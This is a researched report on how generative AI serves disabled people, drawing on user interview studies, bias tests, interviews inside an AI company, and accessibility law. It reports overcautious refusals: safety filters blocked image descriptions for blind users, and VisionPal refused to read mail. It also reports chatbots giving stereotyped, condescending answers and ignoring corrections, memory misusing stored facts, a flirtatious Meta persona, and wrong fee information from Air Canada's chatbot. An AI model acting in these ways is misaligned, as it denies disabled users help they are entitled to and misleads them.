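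- The same participant had separate personas for diet and for other matters. When they asked where to have dinner with a friend, the assistant objected that the suggestion did not suit their diet.
- Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant recorded a client's details as the participant's own.

These were mostly irritations, but the same mechanism could reveal a health condition to a colleague looking at the screen. Users may not know what the assistant has stored. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and about 35% of the users had health information in memory.

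Four of the eight participants who discussed a "remember this" button on each message did not want one. One explained that they could not know in advance when a fact would be relevant. Taheri and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead announce when it uses a stored fact and let the user reject it immediately. Only one participant asked for this, so the researchers present it as an idea to test.

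Blind users who photograph documents have less control over what they disclose, because they may not know what is on the page until the tool has read it. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*. One sorted letters with Seeing AI and realised that a letter might contain something very private. Another never gave AI photos taken in expensive restaurants, because he feared that someone would use them to take away his disability benefits. He did not say that this had happened to anyone.

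Blind participants in the two interview studies differed on using AI for medical matters. Those in *More Than Just Access* generally preferred a person's help with medical and financial information because an error could do serious harm. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study used AI to interpret a mammogram report because she liked keeping it private. The same person may fear both a mistake and an awkward conversation, and have to decide which is worse.

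When people use AI to keep something private, nobody else may check the answer. One woman photographed her pregnancy test, and the AI classified it as positive several times. After more photos, it classified the test as negative, and she was relieved. Sharma and colleagues present this as an example of people choosing independence even though the results vary. But the negative result was no more likely to be right because it came last, and she may have stopped there because it was the one she wanted.

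### Stereotyped answers and pictures

Some disabled people also get insulting or condescending answers. A participant in Taheri and colleagues' study, who has multiple sclerosis and a related anxiety disorder, asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs gentle feedback. It advised them, in effect, to get used to criticism. A writing assistant also suggested describing them as an author "despite having" multiple sclerosis instead of an author "with" it. When a participant in Sharma and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT about blind people, it replied that their other senses were stronger and that they needed looking after. She corrected it, but it did not acknowledge the mistake.

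Other interviewees had the opposite experience. Tonya, a focus group participant with ADHD and diabetes, felt that AI respected her identity as a disabled person. Lex was glad that ChatGPT understood a way of speaking that often confused other people.

Researchers can test whether a model regularly produces such stereotypes by giving it the same task many times. Special Olympics, which organises sport for people with intellectual disabilities, did this with Oregon State University. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* reports that the team had five leading models write roughly 25,000 stories about ordinary situations, such as crossing a street or working at a job. Half the stories were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis. A separate AI system then analysed the stories for bias.

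In the generated stories, characters with intellectual disabilities tended to be younger, even when the prompt gave no age. They had more supervision and made fewer of their own decisions. The stories also used them more often as a source of inspiration. Special Olympics calls the pattern "automated ableism", meaning prejudice against disabled people that software repeats at scale.

Comparing the two halves is a strong design, but the results need some care because the AI that judged the stories may have learned the same stereotypes, or may have counted any mention of support as bias. Many people with intellectual disabilities do have support workers, so a story can reasonably include one. It becomes a problem when a model adds a supervisor by default to a story about crossing a street. Disability Scoop gives no figures for the size of the differences.

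Models can also make disabled people's lives look too pleasant. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models to write social media posts as a person with a disability. Each model wrote ten posts for every combination of six topics and six disability descriptions, including blindness, deafness, autism and depression, for a total of 360. Each model also wrote 360 posts as a person with no stated disability. They compared the posts with real Reddit posts by disabled people.

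Posts written by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral were more positive than real Reddit posts and left out much of the difficulty that disabled people described. The models disproportionately mentioned career and entertainment when writing as nondisabled people. Part of the difference in mood may arise because people often write on Reddit when they need support. This cannot explain the difference in topics, which appeared between two sets of posts by the same models. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

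One study found dependence and the other found cheerfulness, but these findings are compatible, since a childlike character who inspires everyone is both dependent and cheerful. Neither portrayal leaves much room for a disabled adult with a job and ordinary complaints, and a company that checked only for hostile or negative language could miss both.

The main evidence on images is older. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Mack and others found that image generators often fell back on simplified types that reinforced misconceptions about disability. This fits the 2023 account of Midjourney repeatedly getting assistive technology wrong. When focus-group participants complained about images, they mostly raised race and gender. Sara, who has paraplegia, tried to vary the people in her images and kept getting the same white man. Ann, who has chronic pain and uses image tools in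 her creative work, asked for Black women making Christmas ornaments and got what looked like the same woman several times. Both then had to write longer requests, which adds work for people who use the tools to save effort.

Stereotypes can do more harm when a model makes decisions about people. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked CVs lower when they included disability-related achievements, such as a leadership award or a scholarship. Applicants would be unlikely to know this had happened, so interviews with them would probably miss this kind of harm.

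### What small samples can establish

One well-described case is enough to show that a problem can happen. The case of the participant whose assistant kept mentioning the bottle cap shows that an assistant's memory can misapply a fact about someone's care. Interviews can also reveal problems that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a survey, such as when people use AI to avoid asking colleagues for help and then have to ask them to check its output.

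The absence of a problem from a small study means much less. If a fault affects 5% of users, there is a 54% chance that nobody in a random sample of 12 people has met it (0.95^12), and about a 14% chance in a sample of 39. The actual samples were not random either, and many participants were experienced with technology, so they may rarely meet the problems that stop a beginner.

The counts do not measure how common an experience is. If seven of 12 people welcomed memory, that does not mean that 58% of disabled users do, and Taheri and colleagues warn against reading their numbers this way. The studies also did not interview nondisabled people for comparison. Cha and colleagues' participants had good reasons to believe that they were more exposed to AI errors than their sighted coworkers, but nobody measured the difference.

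Most of the studies recruited people who already used AI. *More Than Just Access* and Sharma and colleagues required prior use. Taheri and colleagues also looked for people who had cut back on AI, and found two. Like the foundation's survey, the interviews therefore probably missed most people who gave up early.

Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the focus groups, the disclosure interviews and *More Than Just Access* all recruited partly or mainly through the National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation. Some people may have taken part in more than one study, and members may share advice about which tools to use and what to distrust. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting through eye clinics, libraries or benefits offices, where they would also meet people who belong to no disability organisation.

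## Interviews inside an AI company: why the problems are missed

Disabled users can describe a chatbot's faults, but they rarely know why the company released it with them. In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons by interviewing 25 people who work on generative AI at one large technology company.

The interviewees included data scientists, product managers, designers and safety analysts. Nineteen had worked on responsible AI, the field that deals with harms such as bias, and 12 had worked on accessibility. Seven were disabled. In hour-long interviews, they discussed up to three of their projects and pointed out where disability had come up or should have. Moharana and colleagues do not name the company, but all six worked there, and five give Google as their affiliation.

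### Two reviews and the gap between them

The company expects every new product to meet two sets of rules before launch.

| | Accessibility rules | Responsible AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ordinary websites, apps and desktop programs | Harms from AI, such as stereotypes and unsafe content |
| Level of detail | Specific faults, their effect on users and how to fix them | Broad principles that staff have to interpret |
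| Who usually checks | The product team itself | A central team |
| How often they change | At regular intervals | Often, including during the interviews |

The company's accessibility rules clearly cover missing captions. For chatbots, they deal with the page around the answer, while the responsible AI rules deal with whether the answer is biased or unsafe. A team could follow both and still release a chatbot that explains a bus route with a diagram made of dashes and slashes. A screen reader would read out the punctuation, and a blind user would learn nothing about the route. WCAG, which the company's accessibility rules resemble, does not give guidance on a model's answers either, according to Moharana and colleagues.

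The company generally had no process for deciding which review should handle an unclear case. One safety analyst raised accessibility problems when they seemed especially serious, but said there was no clear line for when to do so. For some launches, her team had not asked whether the product worked with a screen reader. She also said she did not know much about accessibility, so whether a problem was raised depended on the judgement of someone whose job was safety analysis.

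Better rules would prevent only some of these failures, because teams also missed problems that the existing rules covered. One voice product lacked the captions the company requires, and the team panicked when it found out. A manager on the project said this happened because no one was responsible for accessibility. On another project, a research manager estimated that 80% of the team had no accessibility experience, although all employees get some training on supporting disabled users.

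### Bias tests that leave out disability

Moharana and colleagues found that the company's staff tested for other kinds of bias before disability, but found no rule excluding disability from the tests. One safety analyst said the team tested for gender, race and religion but had never focused on disability. A researcher who proposed adding it found that product teams usually ignored the idea or dropped it, sometimes because of limited resources.

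Another analyst reviewed a system for detecting people in images and videos. Its developers had compared its performance across genders, skin tones and ages, but they seemed confused when the analyst asked whether they had done the same for people with disabilities or unusual bodies. A detector trained mostly on people who are standing could plausibly miss someone in a wheelchair.

Some interviewees had seen problems that such tests might have caught. One image model drew an extra hand on a disabled person but not on other people. Another drew an angry old man in a wheelchair. One early model over-represented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy. An engineer traced this to particular training data but never tried to correct it because that would have been complicated.

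The same engineer suspected that the company's models often portrayed disabled people as inspirational because the company had designed them to be positive and agreeable. That would fit the cheerful posts that Bombieri and colleagues found when models wrote as disabled people. If the engineer is right, the company would have to change this deliberate design as well as add more varied training data.

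The bias extends beyond pictures and stories. Taheri and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models associated disability with negative feelings and toxic language. Moharana and colleagues cite evidence that automatic toxicity filters rate prejudice against disabled people differently than disabled people do, so a company that relies on a general filter may miss this prejudice.

*Harm is not Universal* (2026) describes a more specific test that turns safety rules for a particular community into yes-or-no questions about each generated picture. For people with dwarfism, the questions include whether an adult is wearing children's clothes, is in a magical setting or is dressed up to entertain others. The rules on blindness state that blind people's eyes usually look typical, though they may be shut or unfocused. A filter for hate or violence would probably allow a cheerful picture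 that shows someone with dwarfism as a fairy-tale character.

### Release documents from Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before releasing it. Two cards from September 2026 suggest that disability still gets little attention as a separate subject.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but no heading in its table of contents mentions disability or accessibility. Its section on bias covers political even-handedness, elections and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which measures how often a model gives stereotyped answers. That benchmark includes questions about disability, so Anthropic tests for some disability bias. It also tests how the model handles conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, which affect some disabled people. But a model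 that avoids stereotypes can still give answers that a disabled person cannot use.

The model safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate set of tests for users under 18, in six categories, but no equivalent set for disabled users. Its image tests measure whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, not how often it misreads a blurred medicine label.

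The companies may still test with disabled people, and they may report accessibility checks elsewhere, as Google does in its conformance report for Gemini. But a conformance report mainly covers the product's interface, and a system card mainly covers the model's behaviour, so both can leave out the accessibility of the answers, just as the two reviews can both miss it.

A system card can include such tests. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, from 2023, describes how Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, tested the model with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people between March and early August of that year. OpenAI reported that by September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day. The testing was an obvious step because OpenAI was working with a company whose customers are blind. General chatbots also have many blind users, but their developers usually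 have no such partner.

### Two disabled people in a study of 20

A manager of user research told Moharana and colleagues that the team aimed for 10% of participants to identify as disabled, which means two people in a study of 20. If one is deaf and the other has ADHD, the study includes nobody who uses a screen reader, a switch or voice control.

Even without a quota, a small study will usually include no one with a given uncommon condition. If a condition affects 2% of people, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen participants has it is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

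The team would need about 150 people for a 95% chance of including someone with a condition that affects 2% of the population. The 10% target for disabled participants may even lower the chance of including such a person. If one in six people has a significant disability, as the WHO estimates, a random group of 20 would include about three disabled people. If the team stops at two, which meets the target, the chance that either has the condition falls to about 23%.

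Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting people with a particular condition or way of using a computer, but interviewees found that hard too. One team, whose image model drew people with limb differences badly, considered looking for colleagues with prosthetic limbs. The company's standard recruitment form had only three questions about disability, which were too general to identify these colleagues, and the team could not find a suitable group.

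Including disabled people takes extra time and money, and one researcher had to justify recruiting participants whom the company might consider "niche". The researcher also worried about asking too much of small groups of people. The same researcher had once planned a study of how employees who use assistive technology get IT support, but approval took so long that the team moved on to other priorities and the study never happened.

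The approval rules protect people's personal information, so dropping them would put that information at risk. A company could instead keep a paid panel of disabled people who have already agreed to take part in research. Teams could then consult them without starting the approval process from the beginning.

### Speech left out of the data

A data scientist described analysing speech recordings, some of which were unintelligible. A colleague said these probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody confirmed this, and there was no plan for handling the recordings, so the data scientist left them out.

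Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of the words wrong in 950 recordings and 70% wrong in another 50 of the same length. Its overall error rate is 8.25%. If someone removes those 50 recordings from the test, the error rate falls to 5%, but the product works no better for the people who made them.

It is normal to remove recordings that are unintelligible because of a broken microphone, but a mistake to remove them because the speaker has an unusual voice. Data scientists cannot easily tell the two apart, because few datasets record whether a speaker has a disability. Another data scientist compared finding disabled people's data to looking for a needle in a haystack. To label this data, the company would have to ask people about their health, which would require their consent and a good reason to ask. The Speech Accessibility Project avoids this difficulty by collecting recordings specifically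 from people whose conditions affect their speech.

People who cannot use a product also rarely give feedback on it. The data scientist who made the haystack comparison pointed out that someone who cannot hold a spoken conversation with a voice product cannot use it to report the problem either. A team that hears no complaints may conclude the product works well. It could learn more by checking how many people tried the product once and never came back, and by offering another way to report problems, such as email.

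### Experts who leave and costs nobody planned for

Staff do not all need to be accessibility experts if they can find one, but finding one had become harder at this company. Because of a reorganisation and layoffs, one manager lost the expert who was going to help her team. A product manager with more than ten years at the company remembered a central team with a contact link or office hours, but now found mostly templates and self-service tools. One researcher said technology companies alternate between central teams and experts spread across products. Each change can cut staff off from the informal contacts they rely on.

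AI projects also need people who understand accessibility and people who understand machine learning. An engineering manager who was building a communication tool knew about accessibility but needed a machine learning specialist to help create a balanced dataset. The manager wanted someone willing to tell the team when it was wrong. The team found enough such people, but the manager doubted that every project could.

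Even when staff agreed that a problem existed, they argued about who should fix it. A software team and its partner hardware team each thought the other was responsible for an accessibility fault. A research manager said the recurring question in every AI accessibility project was who would pay for the research, data and staff. The manager thought teams should include these costs in their original budgets instead of expecting someone else to pay later.

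Generative AI makes such disputes more likely because one team often builds a product on another team's model. Suppose a chatbot keeps answering in tables that are hard to follow with a screen reader. The model's developers could train it to use fewer tables, the product team could display them differently, and a business customer could instruct the model to avoid them. Each can reasonably argue that someone else is better placed to fix the problem. The company could settle the dispute by making the team that releases the product responsible for the fault until another team agrees to take it on.

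### When a safety filter blocks a description

The two sets of rules can also conflict. One team wanted to let blind and low-vision people ask questions about images. The company's safety filter blocked pornographic and other inappropriate material, so the tool would not describe some pictures that sighted users could see. The safety analyst who reviewed the project thought the company should make an exception to its responsible AI policy, because blind users should have access to the same content.

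Filters can block more than pornography. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested models on pictures from collections used to study emotion. GPT-4.1 refused only sexually explicit images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused images of severe violence and gore, including pictures of accident victims and a bloodied child. News photographs can show such things, and sighted readers can see them without going through a filter. An app for blind people may use different settings, so the test does not show what its users would encounter.

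There are also good reasons for the filter. A detailed description of a sexual image is itself sexual content, and a sexualised description of a child would be harmful whoever asked for it. The company usually cannot tell whether a user is blind, so anyone could claim an exemption. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which describes a dataset and rules for safety filters, bars vivid descriptions of explicit or very violent images but allows general information about them, including warnings. A blind person can use a warning to decide whether to keep a picture on their phone, but they learn little from it about what happened in a war photograph.

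One answer is to allow such descriptions in apps made for blind people. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) includes an adapted version of Be My AI's instructions to its model, which allow the model to describe adult content. This avoids asking each user to prove they are blind. But the app still depends on the company that supplies the model, as a dispute about faces showed in 2023.

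That year, Be My AI stopped describing some people's faces. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) explained that OpenAI's model might blur faces or leave them out for privacy. Users complained that they could no longer check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who tested the app, felt he should have the same information as a sighted person, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*.

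Be My Eyes and OpenAI both distinguished describing a face from identifying the person, which raises harder legal questions. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone. According to the National Federation of the Blind's *2024 Resolutions* (2024), one version of the app had refused to describe any picture that contained an identifiable feature of a person, even if that person had taken the picture, until the problem was fixed. The federation asked the US government to allow detailed descriptions and to stop companies from storing or misusing the pictures.

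The compromise on faces gave blind people most of what they wanted and kept the main privacy protection. A company could treat explicit and violent images similarly, by giving a warning and then, if the user asks, a plain factual description. It could still ban sexual descriptions of children in every case. None of these sources shows how often filters block blind people's photos in daily life, but VisionPal refused to read some participants' mail, which suggests that pornography is not the main issue for most users.

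### What worked at the company

Staff could cite launch requirements when arguing for accessibility. Products had to meet the minimum accessibility rules, and exceptions were usually temporary and needed approval from senior leaders. The manager whose voice product had no captions had noticed earlier that the project's requirements did not mention accessibility. She added it, found people to help with testing and spent about six months reminding colleagues. The lead programme manager eventually found some money for the work. The voice product's manager thought people had become tired of hearing about it.

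Volunteers also filled some of the gaps. Outside their normal jobs, employees from different groups, including disabled people, tested the company's models for harmful answers. A network of disabled employees collected feedback from its members, met senior staff and argued for including accessibility in company-wide goals. This work is valuable, but it can stop when a volunteer changes jobs or becomes too busy. It also gives disabled employees extra work that their colleagues don't have.

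A research manager won support from executives by describing the "curb cut" effect. Cities cut ramps into kerbs for wheelchair users, but people with prams and suitcases use them too. Accessible AI features could likewise become popular with everyone. This is a good argument for captions or dictation, but a much weaker one for recognising severely slurred speech, which few people need but could make an enormous difference to them. If leaders pay only for features with wide appeal, the people with the greatest difficulties may have to wait longest. Other companies have made improvements specifically for disabled users, such as the image descriptions that Adobe Research developed for Firefly.

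The interviews are limited to one company, and smaller companies may have no accessibility review at all. Moharana and colleagues usually spoke to only one person from each team, so they could not check one side's account of a dispute against the other's. They recruited partly through accessibility discussion groups, and one interviewee had signed up to make clear that the company needed to do better. People who saw no problem may have been less likely to volunteer.

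The researchers worked for the company they were studying. This probably helped them understand its processes, but interviewees may have been careful about criticising their employer to colleagues. The published findings are still quite critical, so the company probably did not remove everything embarrassing. Like the interviews with disabled users, these interviews show that the failures happen, but not how many products each one affects.

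### Who designs the tools and whom researchers study

In *Forgotten Again* (2024), Alshaigy and Grande argue that generative AI tools were developed mostly by nondisabled people, without guidelines for inclusive design. They base this on earlier research and disabled people's accounts of using the tools at work, and warn that the exclusion will continue unless companies prioritize disabled people's needs.

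The company interviews support part of this argument. Staff often included no disabled people in their studies and no disability questions in their tests. But the interviews suggest that hiring disabled people would not be enough, because a disabled employee would face the same short deadlines and disputed budgets as everyone else. *From Awareness to Action* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how disabled developers influence accessibility decisions in software teams.

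AI tools may also repeat the idea that others can speak for disabled people. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* describes a chronically ill researcher, a composite of two people, who used ChatPDF to summarise a paper they knew well. The summary misrepresented the paper by implying that designers should consult caregivers instead of chronically ill people.

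Accessibility researchers also leave some people out. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) examined 506 papers from two major conferences between 2010 and 2019 and found that more than 43% concerned blind and low-vision people. The median study had 13 disabled or older participants. These papers predate today's chatbots, but Sesari and colleagues find that research on AI and disability still concentrates on visual impairment.

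There are practical reasons for this focus. Researchers can observe how blind people use screen readers, missing image descriptions are easy to define, and organisations such as the National Federation of the Blind can help find participants. Vision-language models also offered blind people an obvious new benefit for researchers to study. As a result, a company can find good evidence on errors in image descriptions, while a team asking whether people with intellectual disabilities can follow a chatbot's answers has to rely on small studies such as the Madrid session with 16 students.

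The same imbalance affects research on using AI to repair websites. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* reviewed 38 studies and found that most relied on WCAG, while few used W3C's separate guidance on cognitive accessibility. Tools based on this research are therefore likely to be better at adding missing labels than at making a page easier to understand.

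## What accessibility standards and laws require of AI tools

The W3C publishes WCAG but cannot enforce it. A company has to meet the guidelines only when a law or a customer's contract requires it. For AI tools, whether one does depends on the country, who offers the tool, and what people use it for.

### What WCAG covers in a chat window

WCAG 2.2, the current version, has 55 criteria at levels A and AA. They apply to a chat window as they do to any web page, although W3C did not write them for chatbots. The table lists the criteria that matter most. It also shows which version introduced each one, because several laws still refer to older versions.

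| Criterion | Level | Introduced in | What it means for a chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | A | 2.0 | Icons and generated pictures have a text alternative that serves the same purpose |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | A | 2.0 | Users can open the chat, send a message and copy an answer without a mouse |
| 2.4.3 Focus Order | A | 2.0 | Keyboard focus moves in a sensible order |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | A | 2.0 | Every control has a name in the code, and menus show whether they are open |
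| 2.4.6 Headings and Labels | AA | 2.0 | Headings and labels describe their purpose |
| 2.5.3 Label in Name | A | 2.1 | Voice control responds to the words shown on a button |
| 4.1.3 Status Messages | AA | 2.1 | A screen reader can announce "generating a response" |
| 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication | AA | 2.2 | Logging in does not depend on remembering something or solving a puzzle, with some exceptions |

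The criteria also apply to the formatting of a generated answer. If a chatbot shows a heading in bold without marking it as a heading in the code, the page fails criterion 1.3.1 (Info and Relationships), whether a person or a model wrote the text.

No WCAG criterion requires text to be true. Criterion 1.1.1 comes closest because it requires alt text to serve the same purpose as the picture, and alt text that wrongly describes a generated picture arguably doesn't. But when a blind person photographs a medicine label and asks an AI tool for the dose, the answer is ordinary text, which can meet every criterion and still be wrong.

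WCAG has one criterion on how hard a text is to read, 3.1.5, which calls for a simpler version or extra help when a text requires more than about nine years of schooling. A chatbot with a "simpler version" button might meet it, but the criterion is at level AAA, which none of the laws discussed below requires.

W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) gives fuller advice, such as using common words and short blocks of text and supporting people who have trouble remembering steps. Because it is a note rather than a standard, companies can follow it but cannot claim to conform to it. Drafts of WCAG 3, the planned successor to WCAG 2, include requirements on clear language, but W3C has said that WCAG 3 will take several more years to finish.

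Canada has gone further with a standard on accessible and equitable AI systems, published by the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada, which covers how organisations build and use AI as well as what appears on the screen. *AI Chatbot Accessibility*, a guide from Enabled.in, which sells accessibility services, highlights including disabled people throughout an AI system's life and letting users reach a human agent who gives equally good service. The standard is voluntary unless the Canadian government makes it a regulation.

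The main technical standard in Europe is EN 301 549, which covers software, documents and hardware as well as websites. Its website requirements in version 3.2.1 closely follow WCAG 2.1 at level AA, according to the European Commission's *Accessibility Statement for AI Act Single Information Platform and Service Desk website*. The standard therefore has the same gap on accuracy as WCAG.

### United States

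The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans discrimination against disabled people. Title II covers state and local governments, including public universities, and Title III covers businesses open to the public.

In 2024, the US Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 level AA as the technical standard under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The rule applies to web content and apps that a public body provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". A city that licenses a chatbot for its website is therefore responsible for its accessibility, even though a vendor built it.

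Four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the rule by a year:

- Public bodies serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027 instead of 24 April 2026.
- Smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028 instead of 26 April 2027.

Universities had asked for more time, and a federal office that represents small businesses thought the department had underestimated the costs for small governments. A member of Congress also argued for giving public bodies more time because generative AI could not yet reliably make science and mathematics materials accessible at scale.

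Title II still bans discrimination during the postponement. Reed Smith's *DOJ Extends Digital Accessibility Compliance Dates Under Title II of the ADA* advises public bodies and their contractors to keep working towards the standard, but notes that the Justice Department intends to review the requirements further. Public bodies that receive federal health funding faced a separate deadline in May 2026. In April it was unclear whether the health department would extend it too, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Extends Public Entities' Compliance Deadline for ADA-Related Website Accessibility* (2026).

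Some public bodies already describe the accessibility of their AI tools. The State of Texas, for example, has an accessibility statement for a website with an AI assistant. The statement covers the assistant's answers as they appear on screen and lists known gaps so users can plan around them.

Private businesses have no equivalent technical standard. The Department of Justice began work on one in 2010 but withdrew it in 2017, and the 2024 rule covers only public bodies. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) describes the postponement as relevant to any future rule under Title III. Courts disagree about whether Title III covers a business that exists only online, so whether it covers a company such as OpenAI may depend on where someone sues.

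Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers the technology that federal agencies buy and use. It still relies on WCAG 2.0, from 2008, which has no criterion on status messages. A separate provision on notifying assistive technology of events partly fills this gap. Section 508 also says products should have features that make them simpler for people with limited cognitive, language and learning abilities, but sets no test for this.

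### Conformance reports

Suppliers usually show buyers how a product compares with these rules by filling in the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a form from the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade group. Pittsburg State University, which calls the completed form an accessibility conformance report, asks for this documentation before it buys or renews a product or accepts a donated one. University of Vermont staff must assume that a product presents a high accessibility risk if its supplier cannot or will not provide a VPAT.

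The four companies' public documents differ a great deal:

| Company | Public document | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Conformance reports for Gemini and NotebookLM | A rating for each criterion and the pages with faults |
| Microsoft, through its subsidiary GitHub | Conformance report for GitHub's support portal | A rating for each criterion and the number of high-, medium- and low-priority faults |
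| OpenAI | Trust Portal for ChatGPT | Security certificates |
| Anthropic | Guide to the screen reader mode of Claude Code, its coding tool | How the mode works and its known limitations |

These documents cover different kinds of product, so readers cannot use them to rank the companies. The public part of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* shows no conformance report, but customers have to log in to see some documents. Microsoft also publishes conformance reports for many other products.

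Google tested 31 pages or features of Gemini's web version for its December 2025 report. It rated Gemini as fully supporting 28 of the 55 criteria and partially supporting 23, and it marked the other four as not applicable. It rated no criterion "Does Not Support", which would mean that most of the product fails that criterion.

"Partially Supports" can describe very different situations. Gemini got this rating for text spacing because enlarged spacing cut off some content on one page. It got the same rating for status messages, although Google found unannounced messages on 18 of the 31 pages. GitHub (2026) reduces this ambiguity by counting faults by priority. For status messages, its support portal has only one fault, which is low priority.

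Google's report also appears to contain two mistakes. For criterion 4.1.2, it says that assistive technology cannot determine the name or role of "most, if not all" controls, which by its own definition would mean "Does Not Support". "Cannot" is probably a slip, because the report says elsewhere that the name or role of most controls can be determined. At level A, the report says that Gemini's generated videos lack captions and descriptions, but at level AA it treats audio description as not applicable because the product has no recorded video. Counting the generated videos there too would probably have meant reporting another fault.

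For Section 508, Google also rated Gemini as partially usable by people with limited language, cognitive and learning abilities. It based this rating on 15 WCAG criteria, including ones that cover missing labels and captions. Google's report does not mention whether people could phrase a request or follow the answer, the main problems for the Madrid students. It lists one screen reader, NVDA, and one browser, Chrome, and does not mention tests with disabled users.

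Anthropic publishes a practical guide instead of ratings. In screen reader mode, Claude Code replaces animations with plain text, reads tables as sentences and rings a bell when a reply is ready. One limitation is that the mode doesn't turn on automatically when a screen reader is running. A blind programmer may find the guide more useful than 55 ratings, but a university cannot use it to check whether a product complies with the law.

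Conformance reports give large customers some bargaining power, but people who use a free chatbot at home sign no purchase contract and cannot ask for changes before they start using it.

### European Union

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to a fixed list of services, including consumer banking, e-commerce, e-books, electronic communications, and parts of passenger transport and audiovisual services. Very small service companies are exempt.

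A general chatbot is not on the list. But the Act defines e-commerce as online services through which a consumer can conclude a contract, so the pages where people subscribe to a chatbot probably have to be accessible. It is less clear whether the chatbot itself does. The argument that it does is stronger if people can buy things in the chat, which is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's Trust Portal mentions security rules for the parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments.

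Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned uses of AI that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to disability in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the harm is unintended.

The EU rule against exploiting a user's vulnerability could be hard to apply to cases like that of Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot persona. EU law did not protect him because he lived in the United States. In a similar European case, a court would have to decide whether a chatbot that flirts with everyone "exploits" the vulnerability of one user.

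Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious. Its start date was 2 August 2026. The notice must meet any applicable accessibility requirements, so where these exist, a small icon without a text alternative would not be enough. The Act's introductory text adds that companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them.

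Article 16 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to meet EU accessibility requirements. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants, grade students or assess whether someone qualifies for a loan. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk unless a company offers it for such a purpose.

The EU has postponed this duty. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

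Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help disabled people. Disability data count as sensitive health data, and staff at the company Moharana and colleagues studied had trouble finding enough to test their systems. The change removes only one obstacle, because companies still have to collect and protect the data.

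### A bank's support chatbot

Suppose a bank with customers in the United States and the EU adds a vendor's chatbot to its website. Title III of the ADA covers banks, and the European Accessibility Act covers consumer banking. The Act also requires that the language of a bank's information not exceed level B2 (upper intermediate) on the European scale for language learners.

| What goes wrong | What the accessibility rules say |
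|---|---|
| A keyboard user cannot open the chat | It clearly fails WCAG criterion 2.1.1 |
| The screen reader is silent when the answer arrives | It may fail a criterion, but specialists could disagree about which one |
| The answer is full of legal terms | It probably breaks the EU limit; WCAG at level AA has no equivalent |
| The answer gives the wrong overdraft fee | No accessibility rule covers it |

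It is uncertain whether a chatbot violates WCAG when screen readers don't announce its answers, because an answer probably isn't a status message. In its report on Gemini, Google covered unannounced new content under criterion 1.3.2, which concerns reading order.

The B2 limit comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring clear answers. It doesn't mention generated text, but a bank would find it hard to argue that its own chatbot's answers aren't information from the bank. B2 text is still too difficult for many people with intellectual disabilities.

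The wrong fee falls under general law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave them wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. Disabled customers can make the same kind of claim, but only if they find out that the answer was wrong, and someone who cannot follow the bank's price list is less likely to find out.

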